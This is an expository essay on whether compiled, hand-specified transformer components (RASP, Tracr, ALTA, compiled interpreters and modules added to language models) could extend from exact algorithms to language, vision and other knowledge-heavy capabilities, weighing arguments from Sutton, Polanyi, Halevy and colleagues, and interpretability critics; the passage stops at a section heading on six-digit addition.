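# Whether Hand-Specified Components Could Cover Language, Perception and Other Knowledge-Heavy Capabilities

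## What it means to specify part of an AI system by hand

A hand-specified component is a part of an AI system whose behaviour a human or AI wrote down explicitly instead of fitting it to data. Most of what current AI systems do comes from training, in which engineers choose the general shape of a neural network and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it until the outputs match a very large collection of examples. Some abilities, such as sorting a list, can instead be written down as a procedure, and researchers now have compilers that translate such procedures directly into the numbers of a neural network without any training. It is much less clear whether the same method could work for language, vision and other abilities that seem to rest on a huge and loosely organised body of knowledge.

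People ask whether parts of an AI system could be specified by hand because they know so little about the inside of trained networks. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built the compiler in *Tracr* to produce networks whose workings they already knew, so that they could check whether tools for explaining networks give the right explanation. Every number in a compiled network has a known purpose. This success is then used to support the larger hope that people could design AI instead of growing it from data. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) describes similar work, which starts from explanations in words and writes network weights to carry them out. People disagree about whether this approach can extend from small programs to whole capabilities. A compiled sorting network proves that a neural network can carry a designed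 program, but whether anyone could write the program for recognising a dog remains an open question.

### Weights, training and the transformer

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Its smallest piece, a unit, typically multiplies each input by a fixed number, adds the results and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. The fixed numbers, including the constant, are called weights, and they determine what the network computes. For example, a unit with two inputs, a and b, each either 0 or 1, might compute max(0, a + b − 1). It outputs 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, which is logical AND. Someone who picks the weights 1, 1 and −1 has specified that unit by hand. A large language model has billions of weights, which are set by training rather than picked by a person.

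Gradient descent sets the network's weights, and nobody decides what a particular weight is for. Training starts from random weights. A program runs the network on some examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, and works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the error. It shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats this with new examples, many thousands of times. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, and the error is large when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next.

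Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers at each token's position. These lists are called the residual stream, and each layer adds to them. Attention moves information between positions. It computes a score for every pair of positions, and the softmax function turns each position's scores into shares that sum to one. Each position then receives an average of the information across positions, weighted by its shares. If x is the residual stream, the shares are A = softmax(x W_QK xᵀ), and one attention head adds A x W_OV to the stream. The matrix W_QK determines which positions each position draws from, and W_OV determines what information it copies.

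The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer handles each position separately. It multiplies the position's list of numbers by one matrix, sets negative results to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix: MLP(x) = σ(x W₁) W₂, where σ is the zeroing step. The layer can act as a lookup table in which each unit responds to one input value and its outgoing weights store the output for that value.

### From a program to weights

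*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduces RASP, a programming language designed around the operations of a transformer. A RASP program starts with two sequences, the tokens and their positions (0, 1, 2, ...), and builds further sequences of the same length from them. Elementwise operations change each entry separately, as an MLP layer does. `select` tests every pair of positions against a stated condition and returns a grid of true/false values, which corresponds to an attention pattern in which each position either attends to another or ignores it. `aggregate` takes such a grid and a sequence, and gives each position the average of the sequence entries marked true in that position's row of the grid.

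Reversing a word in RASP takes two lines. The first selects, for each position, the position equally far from the other end, and the second aggregates the letters using that selection. For "hey", the first position gets its letter from the third, the middle one keeps its own, and the third gets its letter from the first, so the output is "yeh". RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers and cannot repeat them at will.

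A RASP program shows how many layers and attention heads a task needs, but Weiss and colleagues still used training to get the weights in their experiments. Tracr compiles a RASP program into weights without training. It first builds a graph of the program's operations and computes which values each one can take. It then turns every elementwise operation into an MLP block and every select–aggregate pair into an attention head, and assigns these to layers so that each operation runs after the ones it depends on. Each variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream. Finally, Tracr fills in the weight matrices.

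The main example of Lindner and colleagues computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. With the variables renamed, the program is:

```
is_x    = (tokens == "x")
so_far  = select(indices, indices, <=)
share   = aggregate(so_far, is_x)
```

The compiled network has a residual stream of 14 numbers per position. Twelve encode the input (the token, its position and a constant 1), and the other two hold `is_x` and `share`. The first line of the program becomes an MLP layer. In effect, one unit responds to the dimension for "this token is x", and its outgoing weight writes a 1 into `is_x`.

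The second line becomes W_QK. Tracr starts from a matrix with one row for each position that attends and one column for each position it could attend to. It writes a 1 wherever the column's position is no later than the row's and a 0 everywhere else. It adds one more entry, ½, for a special token at the start of every input, so that a position with nothing to select can attend there harmlessly. Then it multiplies everything by 100. Softmax never gives a share of exactly zero, but widening the gaps between scores makes the unwanted shares negligible. With scores of 100 for selected tokens, 50 for the start token and 0 for the rest, the start token's share is about 2 × 10⁻²² of a selected token's.

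The third line becomes W_OV, which here only has to copy `is_x` into `share`. For the input x, a, c, x, the attention shares and results are as follows.

| Position | looks at x | looks at a | looks at c | looks at x | `share` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (x) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 (a) | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| 2 (c) | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | 0 | ⅓ |
| 3 (x) | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ½ |

At position 2, the head averages a 1 (for x) and two 0s (for a and c), which gives ⅓. A reader can check the network entry by entry, since the entry in row 2, column 1 means only that position 2 attends to position 1.

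This clarity takes extra space and depends on simplifications. Each variable has dimensions reserved for it throughout the network, even if only one layer uses it. Sah (2026) points out in *A CPU Inside an LLM* that RASP and Tracr also assume constant terms in the MLP layers, absolute position numbers and a residual stream that is never rescaled, which don't hold in current language models. Putting compiled modules into pretrained models therefore took further work, but Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM2*, list a processor and a file system among those already added.

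### What people have compiled so far

Tracr can compile versions of all the tasks in the RASP paper, including counting tokens, sorting, and checking whether several kinds of brackets balance. It has trouble when an operation depends on many variables, because it stores the operation as a table with an entry for every combination of values. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) replaces those tables with rules. Each rule states a few conditions and one consequence, and any variable that no rule mentions stays the same. The paper's example is checking whether a string belongs to a vocabulary. For strings of N letters from an alphabet of K, a full table needs Kᴺ units, while a rule set needs one rule per word. For eight-letter strings in the English alphabet, the table would need about 209 billion units, while a vocabulary of 50,000 words would need 50,000 rules.

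ALTA also adds loops. It compiles programs to transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly, and a program can include a stopping condition. One example is its parity program, which computes whether the number of 1s in a string is odd or even. The first position is marked as finished from the start. In each pass, a position whose left neighbour has finished combines the neighbour's running answer with its own bit and marks itself as finished. After N − 1 passes, the last position in a string of length N holds the answer.

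With these two tools, Shaw and colleagues compiled an adder that got every sampled sum right for numbers of up to 50 digits. They also compiled a solution to SCAN, a benchmark in which a system must turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The SCAN program parses the command into a tree, then walks through the tree to produce the actions. Its variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of values, yet the compiled MLP layers need fewer than 2,000 units. The longest commands take up to 512 layers. The compiled transformer made no mistakes on the hard test sets, where transformers the researchers trained in the usual way did poorly.

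People have also compiled interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. ALTA includes one for SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction that can express any computation if it has unlimited memory. According to *Loom* (2026), Tzamos fitted an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format that web browsers run, into a transformer with seven layers and only 36 numbers per position. A network that contains an interpreter can in principle run any program that fits in its memory, so computing power is no longer the obvious obstacle, but someone still has to supply the program.

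The programs that exist are small. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes two collections that researchers use for testing, one with 121 RASP programs, which GPT-4 wrote, and one with 86. *The New Compiler Stack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 159 studies on language models and compilers, discusses RASP, Tracr and ALTA as a separate line of work and finds it significantly limited in both the scale of the programs and the variety of operations it can handle. The limited variety of operations matters for language because a language model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and neither Tracr nor ALTA offers real support for programs that output probabilities. A better compiler could add that support, but it would still need a program that computes the probabilities.

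Until recently, people and conventional compilers wrote all hand-specified components. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that frontier language models can now write a small network's weights from the description of a game, which may change how much of a system can be specified.

### Four grades of specification

There are many options between writing every weight by hand and training every weight, and they are easy to conflate. It helps to separate a component's mechanism, the procedure it follows, from its content, the facts the procedure uses. In a component that suggests the next word from the last few, for example, the mechanism is the procedure for choosing a word, and the content is the facts about which words tend to follow which.

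A person could write both the procedure and the table it uses. They decide that the component will look up the last two words in the table, and they fill in the entries themselves, such as suggesting "City" after "New York". The Tracr and ALTA programs are fully written in this sense, and so is any conventional program whose author supplied all the rules.

A person can also write the mechanism and a formula, and have a computer work out the content from data. Magnusson, Smith and Koh (2026), in *The COUNT*, do this with a table of word sequences. The score of a next word is the number of times it followed the current phrase in a large body of text, divided by the number of times the phrase occurred. If the word never followed that phrase, its score is 0.4 times its score for the same phrase without the first word. This requires no gradient descent, and applying the formula to the same text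 always produces the same table. Their largest table takes up 797 gigabytes. They feed it into an otherwise ordinary language model with a billion weights, which then predicts text as well as one trained with 57% more computation. They can also swap in a table counted from legal or mathematical text without retraining anything.

In the third grade, a person writes the mechanism and training supplies the content. Magnusson and colleagues compare their method with one of this kind, in which a fixed arithmetic rule assigns rows of a table to each phrase and gradient descent sets the numbers in those rows. An engineer can say what the table is for and which rows "New York" will use, but not what the numbers in them mean. Learned content can be easier to interpret than this. Kwon and Rager (2024), in *RASP*, describe a method by Friedman, Wettig and Chen that restricts a transformer to RASP-like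 operations, trains it to choose among them, and converts the result into Python code that people can read.

At the far end, almost everything is learned, as in an ordinary language model. Whatever the model has learned about "New York" is somewhere in its weights, mixed in with everything else, rather than in a table of next words. People still write the architecture and the training procedure, but they write much the same ones whether the model ends up good at French or at chess.

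Only the fully written component is hand-specified in the strict sense. The counted table is a borderline case because a person wrote the formula, but the table's behaviour depends on the text it was counted from. When a counted table improves a language model, that supports the use of simple, inspectable mechanisms, but it doesn't show that people can write the knowledge down themselves.

### Exact algorithms and knowledge-heavy capabilities

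Sorting a list is an exact algorithm, meaning it has a short, complete statement and one right answer for every input. The Tracr version takes four lines. For each number, it counts how many others in the list are smaller and moves the number to the position given by that count. This works on lists without repeats, and adding a small amount to each number based on its original position handles repeats. These rules cover every list, so new examples would never require changing them.

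Telling a joke from an insult is a knowledge-heavy capability, meaning that it depends on very many facts, exceptions and regularities that hold only to a degree. "You'd be late to your own funeral" is affectionate between old friends and probably an insult from a manager in a performance review. Judging the remark requires knowing the idiom, who is speaking to whom, what happened between them before, and whether lateness is a sore point. Any rule about these things has exceptions (the old friends may have fallen out last week), and the exceptions have exceptions. Some remarks are partly joke and partly insult, and reasonable people will disagree about them.

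Some language tasks, like some mathematical ones, can be specified completely by hand. SCAN's commands are roughly English, but a small grammar covers all of them, so ALTA could compile the whole task. Even mundane tasks can be much harder to specify. In *Program-as-Weights*, Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues (2026) collected everyday programming jobs that resist clean rules, such as picking out the log messages that deserve an alert or repairing badly formatted data. They had a language model write ordinary Python for 100 such jobs and tested each program on four examples. For 33 of the jobs, the program failed all four. A small neural network that they had adapted to each job got 63.6% of those same 132 examples right. This comparison favors the network because it includes only examples where Python had failed, and a single automated attempt is weak evidence of what a patient programmer could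 write in a month. On each of the other 67 jobs, the Python program got at least one example right. Explicit rules can therefore handle some fuzzy tasks at least in part, but how much more they could handle with more rules and better writers is disputed.

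## The case that hand specification stops at exact algorithms

Someone can accept that Tracr and ALTA do everything their designers intended and still doubt that hand specification will ever reach language or vision. The doubt rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Compilation into weights needs an explicit program to start from.
2. For knowledge-heavy capabilities, nobody can state such a program.
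3. A program long enough to cover one of these capabilities would be too long for anyone to write or keep up to date.

If all three are true, every compiled network comes from the small class of tasks that someone already had a program for. The successes are then weak evidence that hand specification could cover most of what AI does. It would work well for sorting, arithmetic and bracket checking, but not for tasks like telling a joke from an insult.

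### A compiler needs a finished program

The premise that compilation adds no knowledge is almost indisputable. No step of Tracr's compilation adds a fact that the program's author left out, so the compiler is not the reason there is no compiled dog recogniser. Lindner and colleagues warn that their compiled models are "not necessarily realistic".

An explicit program doesn't have to be short, though. Tracr's lookup tables could hold a program that consisted mostly of facts. A table that pairs every possible photograph with the right answer is a program for recognising dogs. Nobody could build it, because there are too many photographs. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, 2009) puts the number of possible two-megabyte photographs at 256 to the power of 2,000,000, which has about 4.8 million digits. A trained network that recognises dogs is also a program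 of a kind, since it is a finite list of numbers with a fixed procedure for using them. Programs for knowledge-heavy capabilities therefore exist, so the argument has to be about programs that a person could write from what they know.

### Knowing without being able to tell

The idea that people can't state what they know is much older than deep learning. Polanyi observed in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that a person can ride a bicycle with no idea, or a completely wrong one, of how they keep their balance. He also pointed out that almost any description of a friend fits millions of strangers, yet people who know the friend can pick them out at a glance. British police at the time had witnesses assemble a likeness from slides of 550 facial characteristics, such as eyes, lips and chins, but the result still served only as one clue among others.

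Polanyi later expressed the idea in *The Tacit Dimension* as "we can know more than we can tell", and economists call it Polanyi's paradox. Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, argues that Polanyi anticipated much of the history of computerisation, because programmers could automate only work that somebody could describe.

Polanyi argued that people can teach a skill without fully defining it, because a lesson relies on the pupil's own intelligent effort. Definitions of words have the same gap. Explaining "dog" ends in pointing at some dogs, and the listener has to work out what they have in common. A child can do that, but a compiler given the same explanation has nothing to translate. Labelling training pictures is also a way of pointing at instances, and gradient descent finds what they have in common, as the pupil does in Polanyi's account. This is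 a good explanation of why training succeeded on tasks where instructions had failed.

A rule may exist even when the people who follow it can't state it, and Polanyi didn't claim otherwise. He allowed that people might find out how cyclists balance. He also described experiments in which psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to anticipate the shocks but named the wrong syllables when asked. Once somebody had identified the right ones, the subjects could notice them easily, and some avoided the shocks deliberately. In another experiment, people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel. The experimenters could record the twitch by amplifying its electrical signal a million times. In both cases, an outside investigator could state what the subjects knew but couldn't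 put into words.

Polanyi thought that investigations of a skill would always be incomplete, because learning its separate movements doesn't teach anyone how to coordinate them. This is a serious obstacle for a person learning from a manual, but less clearly one for a machine, because an investigator who had measured the coordination could write that down too.

### Three different claims

"Nobody could write a program for that" can mean at least three things. People who say it often don't distinguish them, though different evidence bears on each. It can mean that no compact program exists, where "compact" means far shorter than a table of cases. It can mean that a compact program exists but nobody can state it. Or it can mean that people could state the program with enough effort, but training takes less effort.

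| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| No compact program exists | Every attempt to shorten a working system costs accuracy on rare cases | A much shorter system that matches the original on rare cases too |
| One exists, but nobody can state it | A system is known to be highly compressible, yet skilled investigators keep failing to explain it | Somebody extracts a readable, working program from a trained network |
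| People could state it, but training is cheaper | Written rules reach the same accuracy at a higher total cost | The cost of writing and updating rules falls below the cost of training |

The claims also differ in how long they would hold. If no compact program exists, people will never find one, even with better tools, and hand specification would need a very long program. If people can't state the program, better ways of studying brains and networks might solve that. If the obstacle is only a difference in price, it could disappear in a year.

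### Whether a compact program exists

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, makes the boldest version of the case against specifying knowledge by hand. He calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and says researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries. He considers these part of an endlessly complex outside world, so he argues that designers should build in only the methods that can find and capture that complexity.

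His evidence is that systems built on human knowledge lost a series of contests in fields such as vision and speech recognition. Those losses show that researchers' particular accounts of seeing or hearing were worse than what training found with more computation. They don't show that the complexity is endless, since those systems would also have lost if a compact account existed but nobody had thought of it. Econlib's *learning the bitter lesson in 2026* restates the lesson as the claim that methods that scale with computation outperform methods that rely on human expertise, which could be true even if a compact program for vision existed.

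Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, all at Google, give more direct evidence. They contrast physics, which has formulas as short as f = ma, with English, for which a grammar of more than 1,700 pages is still informal and incomplete. They also describe a program by Hays and Efros that fills the hole left by removing an object from a photograph, using pixels from a collection of other photographs. The program did poorly when the collection held thousands of photographs and quite well when it held millions. That improvement, with the same program and about a thousand times as much content, is what one would expect if most of the capability lay in the content.

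Much of that content is rare. Halevy and colleagues found that throwing away rare events in web data was almost always a mistake, because rare events are collectively frequent. Statisticians say such data has a long tail. Photographs of a dog in a raincoat or a dog seen from directly below are unusual, but a large share of dog photographs are unusual in some way.

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) presents a theoretical model of learning from this sort of data. A learner in the model has to memorise odd individual examples to get close to the best possible accuracy, as *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) explains. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a fifth of the pictures a system will be given belong to thousands of rare types, and that it saw each type once in training. If it keeps only the general patterns, it may go wrong on up to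 a fifth of its inputs, whereas remembering each odd example gives it a chance of getting similar pictures right.

This result supports the claim that knowledge-heavy capabilities need a lot of stored detail, but it is about learners. A learner memorises an odd case when it can't infer the right answer from the other cases it has seen. Someone specifying a component by hand may know a rule that covers the odd case, as a zoologist knows that visible ear flaps separate sea lions from true seals. The theory doesn't establish how many memorised cases such rules could replace, which is an empirical question.

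Critics of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts and steps that people can follow, have reached a similar position. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott note that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and doubt that anyone could explain its behaviour in less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If someone could, they add, the model itself could probably be orders of magnitude smaller. They accept that researchers can compress a model a great deal by identifying its core features, but argue that this loses the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and where many of the risks lie.

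Their argument works well against short explanations but is much weaker against long programs, because a paragraph and a terabyte differ in length by a factor of about a billion. A one-gigabyte program would be a million times longer than the explanation they rule out and a thousand times shorter than a one-terabyte model. At 40 characters a line, it would have 25 million lines, comparable to a large operating system. Teams write and repair operating systems even though no single person understands all of one.

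The size of the weights file is also only an upper limit on how much a program would have to contain. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that models often behave largely the same overall after researchers remove entire layers. They take this as a sign that the organisation of the parts matters more than the parts. It could equally mean that much of the file is redundant, unless the removed layers were needed for edge cases. Settling this would require testing the models on rare inputs before and after the removal.

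### Whether anyone could state it

Andrej Karpathy, a former head of self-driving software at Tesla, gave the best-known statement of the view that training produces programs people can't write. In a 2017 essay, he called hand-written code "Software 1.0" and trained networks "Software 2.0". He restates the idea in *Verifiability* (2025), where he says that engineers specify an objective, such as accuracy at classifying pictures, and gradient descent searches the space of possible programs for one that meets it. People now get programs this way that they "could never hope to write by hand".

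This view grants that the program exists, since the search finds it, but holds that people have no way of writing it themselves. According to Karpathy, the older kind of software easily automates what people can specify, while the newer kind easily automates what they can verify. A task is easy to verify when a system can attempt it many times, start afresh each time and get an automatic score. Checking whether a network has correctly labelled a picture of a dog takes only the right label, while specifying how to label it takes a theory of what dogs look like.

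Tesla is the standard example of the switch from hand-written rules to training. According to *Karpathy* (Trencseni, 2025), a summary of one of Karpathy's talks, the company replaced rules written in C++ with vision networks. A commercial team that had already paid for working rules had good reason to keep them if they were good enough, so the replacement is decent evidence that training was better value. It can't show whether the rules had reached a limit or would have kept improving with more work.

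The experience of interpretability researchers is better evidence on whether people can state such programs, because a complete explanation of a trained network could serve as the missing program. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe discouraging results. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, performed one task. They found a group of components that seemed to perform it, but the components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Other researchers thought they had found what a single neuron in the language model BERT responded to, but the pattern disappeared when they tried a different dataset. Sparse autoencoders, a newer technique for splitting a network's activity into a small number of meaningful features, did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

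Interpretability researchers dispute the overall verdict. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, writes that the number of success stories is rising fast. Both sides could be right, since a method can find many useful facts about a network without coming close to a full account of it. Writing a component by hand requires the full account, or at least enough of it to make a working program. Partial successes do little to help someone write a dog recogniser, though they weaken any claim that what networks learn is unreadable in principle.

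Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in a 2018 interview quoted by Hendrycks and Hiscott that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago". This is a reasonable inference about simple rules, because many able people looked for them over several decades, but a poor one about programs with millions of rules, which very few people have tried to write. The main exception is Cyc, a decades-long project to write down common sense.

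It is also hard to know which part of the earlier attempts failed. Halevy and colleagues distinguish how a system represents knowledge, how it acquires that knowledge, and how it draws conclusions from it. The hand-coded systems of the 1980s typically combined formal logic, a team of graduate students and complicated inference rules. They may have failed because formal logic handles matters of degree badly, or because there were too few students. A project with a different representation and many more writers would test an approach that those systems did not.

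### Writing and maintaining a very long program

Project Halo encoded material from a chemistry textbook so that a computer could reason with it. Halevy and colleagues thought it did an excellent job, but at a cost of $10,000 per page. They point out that nobody could pay that for the trillion pages of the web. The total would be ten quadrillion dollars, on the order of a hundred times what the world economy produces in a year.

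That total overstates the problem, because web pages repeat one another and a writer would need to state each fact only once. At $10,000 a page, 1,700 pages of English grammar would cost $17 million, which a large company could afford. A page of grammar may be harder to formalise than a page of chemistry, but the project would be possible even at ten times the cost. The expensive part is the many rarely used concepts, where each additional page covers less of what a system will encounter. The $10,000 price was for work by human specialists, so it is a poor guide to what the same page would cost if an AI model wrote it.

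The work of keeping hand-specified knowledge current is harder to estimate, because people coin new words and change the use of old ones every day. Halevy and colleagues give the example of "Joe's Pizza", a name that hundreds of businesses share and new ones keep adopting. "HP" in a table probably means Hewlett-Packard if the other entries are large technology companies, but it could mean the company Helmerich & Payne if they are stock ticker symbols. Each of these facts is easy to state, but there are very many of them, they change, and choosing between them requires further facts about the context.

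Trained systems also go out of date and cost money to update. But people produce new text and pictures in the course of ordinary life, whereas somebody has to write each new rule on purpose. Halevy and colleagues thought this explained why statistical methods had done so well in translation and speech recognition. People translate and transcribe every day for their own reasons, which leaves huge numbers of worked examples.

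In 2009, however, those methods produced translation systems that consisted mostly of enormous tables of phrases and their translations, in which a person could look up and correct any entry. The paper argues for such tables over abstract features with no counterpart in words, on the grounds that those features are hard to validate. Its case against hand-written rules is thus partly a case for explicit content that computers collect, much like the counted word table of Magnusson and colleagues. It gives less support to the idea that the content must sit in weights that nobody can read.

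### How much human design survives in trained systems

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, which argues that people still build knowledge into AI, but in a different place. His main example is the convolutional network, long the standard design for labelling images. Its designers made it apply the same small detectors across the whole picture, so that it can recognise a dog in the corner as well as one in the centre. A network without that design would have to learn from examples that a dog is still a dog wherever it appears, which Brooks thought would take many times more computation.

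Sutton acknowledges in his own essay that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain kinds of invariance, even though he lists symmetries among the things researchers should not build in. A dog remains a dog wherever it appears in the frame, which is a symmetry that a human wrote into the network. The two men agree on these facts but differ over how much they matter. The example shows that people can specify some general truths about vision compactly and usefully. It also suggests that such truths are not enough on their own, since a convolutional network with random weights can't tell a dog from a bus.

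Brooks wanted designers to add more hand-specified components. People see a red object as red in both sunlight and shade, an ability called colour constancy, and he believed that image networks suffered badly for lack of it. He cited a network for autonomous driving that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person wouldn't make that mistake, he wrote, since the two signs differ in colour, red for stopping and white for speed limits. The example fits both sides of the argument. The rule about signs is trivial to write, but the relation between an object's colour and the pixels in a camera is, by his own account, very complex, and people have trouble stating that sort of knowledge.

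His most ambitious argument is that creating huge training sets and encoding the desired result in their labels builds knowledge in just as much as designing a colour constancy stage does. He calls it "sleight of hand" to describe the outcome as learning without human help. Karpathy has also described human effort moving into data. According to Tenstorrent's *Andrej Karpathy on Building the Software 2.0 Stack*, developers now spend much of their attention curating large, varied and clean datasets, which indirectly influence the resulting code.

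Brooks is right that this is skilled human work and that any fair comparison of costs has to include it. But a person who labels a photograph "dog" gives the answer without explaining how they reached it, and may not know how, as Polanyi observed about recognizing faces. A million labels can therefore hold a great deal of human knowledge without containing one statement that a compiler could use. The human design that remains in trained systems refutes the idea that AI has outgrown human ingenuity, but it barely weakens the premise that there are programs people can't state.

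### Capabilities with exact parts

A stronger objection questions the division of capabilities into exact and knowledge-heavy ones. A system needs both kinds to understand the message "Could we push it to the second Friday after Easter?" Working out what "it" refers to, and whether the sender is being polite or evasive, depends on knowing the people and their history. An exact algorithm can calculate the date, including the date of Easter, for which people have had written procedures for centuries.

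Even strong advocates of learning from data accepted some hand-written rules. The translation systems that Halevy and colleagues describe used memorised phrases wherever they could and added general rules only where these improved the translation, as with dates and numbers. No collection of phrases contains every number, so the engineers wrote a short procedure that covers them all.

The argument against hand specification can accommodate the exact parts of language, such as dates and numbers. Its defenders can say that a single capability may have both an exact part and a fuzzy part, and that compiled examples are still no guide to the fuzzy part. But they can then no longer suggest that hand-specified components are irrelevant to language, and the dispute is then about how large the exact parts are. Dates and numbers make up a small share of most text, but a nearly right answer about them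 is useless. Ordinary software has handled them well for decades, and an AI system can already pass a date to a calendar program and read back the result, so a component compiled into the network's own weights would have to offer something that an outside program does not.

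## The case for putting compiled modules inside trained models

A hybrid system could answer the question about the second Friday after Easter by using a trained model to interpret the message and a compiled procedure to find the date. Supporters of this approach want training to supply the knowledge and compilation to supply the parts that have exact answers. They can accept all three premises of the argument against hand specification, because they don't ask anyone to write down what makes a remark a joke. They object only to using gradient descent to learn long addition from examples when a person can write the correct procedure once.

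Training can be bad at rediscovering a known rule. *Mastering Symbolic Operations* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) trained a small language model called T5 on symbol-handling tasks, including addition and subtraction, with inputs 10 to 20 digits long. The model did best in that range. It did worse on longer inputs, as one might expect, but also on shorter ones. A pupil who had learned column addition wouldn't struggle more with smaller numbers, so T5 had probably learned something narrower than the rule.

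Researchers have tried several ways of joining a compiled module to a model, from running it as a separate network to placing it inside the model's own layers.

### A computer made of weights

The example with the loosest connection to trained language models doesn't use one. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) chose a transformer's weights so that it acts as a simple general-purpose computer when run in a loop. The input holds both the instructions and the data, like a punch card. A fixed number of layers handles function calls, conditional branches and the counter that tracks the current instruction.

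A construction like this can be correct but far too slow to use. Tzamos (2026) addresses this problem in *Can LLMs Be Computers?*, a post from the company Percepta. The interpreter in the post reads a WebAssembly program as tokens and writes each step of its execution as more tokens. To add 3 and 5, for example, the program pushes 3, pushes 5, adds them and outputs the result. The interpreter writes tokens that record 3, 5, 8 and then a halt. Each instruction takes at most five tokens.

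A transformer can't go back and change a token, so it has no memory cells to overwrite. To find out what a cell holds, it has to look back for the step that stored the value. Tzamos does this with attention heads that use only two numbers for each position. A value stored at index j gets the key (2j, −j²), and a lookup of index i uses the query (i, 1). Multiplying and adding gives the score

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²,

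which is largest when j equals i. When the interpreter looks up index 3, for example, the keys for indices 1 to 5 score 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5. The head returns the value with the highest score instead of averaging over all of them.

The two-number limit also makes the lookup fast. Ordinary attention compares the query with every earlier token, so after a million steps each lookup needs a million comparisons. But a pair of numbers is a point on a plane, and the highest-scoring point always lies on the outer boundary of the set. A program that tracks this boundary can search it by repeatedly halving the candidates, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million points. Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens a second on an ordinary processor and a correct solution to a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes.

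Tzamos suggests that a general language model could use such a network as a fast path for heavy computation. But the demonstrations run the interpreter on its own, so they don't show how a language model would determine when to use it.

### Switching between the model and a module

Weng and colleagues compile rules such as addition, subtraction and reversing a string into small transformers, and connect these to an ordinary language model. For each new token, the language model gives every word in its vocabulary a score between 0 and 1. The module has its own vocabulary, generally of fewer than 100 symbols, and gives its answer a 1 and everything else a 0. The system joins the two lists of scores, multiplies the module's part by a switch that is either 0 or 1, and outputs the entry with the highest score. The module has no effect when the switch is 0, but when the switch is 1, its answer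 outscores every word from the language model.

In one example, a language model must calculate 364425 − 216582 while writing out a solution. On its own, it might write 148843, which is 1,000 too high. The subtraction module supplies the correct answer, 147843, and the model continues from there.

A language model wrote the modules for parity, reversal, copying and joining last letters. The researchers showed it 24 Tracr programs, asked it for 20 candidate programs for a new task, and kept those that gave the right answers on examples they had prepared. *Algorithmic Language Models with Neurally Compiled Libraries* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2024) proposes a library of compiled operations, so that a language model wouldn't have to learn common algorithms from scratch.

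### Extra layers in front of the model

A module can also be part of the same network as the language model. Agrawal's Qwenputer adds layers to Qwen3.5-4B, an Alibaba model with about four billion weights. These layers act as a RISC-V processor, a standard design for real chips. A follow-up, QwenPU, adds a unit that handles many numbers at once. Chawla and Dhiman explain that QwenPU can run any small neural network that fits in its memory, including stories260K, a tiny language model that writes children's stories.

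This is extremely slow because the processor works through the tiny model one instruction at a time. Each character of the story takes the large model about 25,000 tokens, so "Once upon a time" would take around 400,000. Chawla and Dhiman built their own system, LM², to avoid the processor. They trained a different story generator whose calculations a compiler could turn directly into layers.

The difficulty was the number format. The large model uses a 16-bit format that represents every whole number up to 256 exactly but has gaps after that, and sums in a normal network would often exceed the limit. Chawla and Dhiman therefore restricted their generator during training. Each of its hidden units adds up whole numbers and outputs 1 if the total z reaches a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. Two ordinary units can reproduce this exactly:

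max(0, z − θ + 1) − max(0, z − θ).

If the threshold is 5, a total of 4 gives 0 − 0, a total of 5 gives 1 − 0, and a total of 8 gives 4 − 3.

Chawla and Dhiman placed the compiled generator's 40 layers in front of the 24 layers of the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B. The generator's layers output zero on ordinary text, so the text passes through them to Qwen. For characters of story text, a flag silences Qwen's layers instead. Each character now takes one token instead of 25,000. But the generator predicts unseen stories less well than stories260K does (1.145 bits per character against 0.894, where lower is better), and its stories become inconsistent about who is in them within a few sentences. The file is 18.1 GB, whereas Qwen alone would take under 2 GB in the same number format.

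The compiled layers matched the generator's reference version in every check, but the system also needs a way to detect when to use them. A separate program prompts Qwen to classify each message as a story request or not, then compares the model's scores for "yes" and "no". In a test, this method identified all 30 story requests but also sent 4 of 30 other messages to the generator, including a question about the history of the Eiffel Tower.

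### Six-digit addition inside a language model

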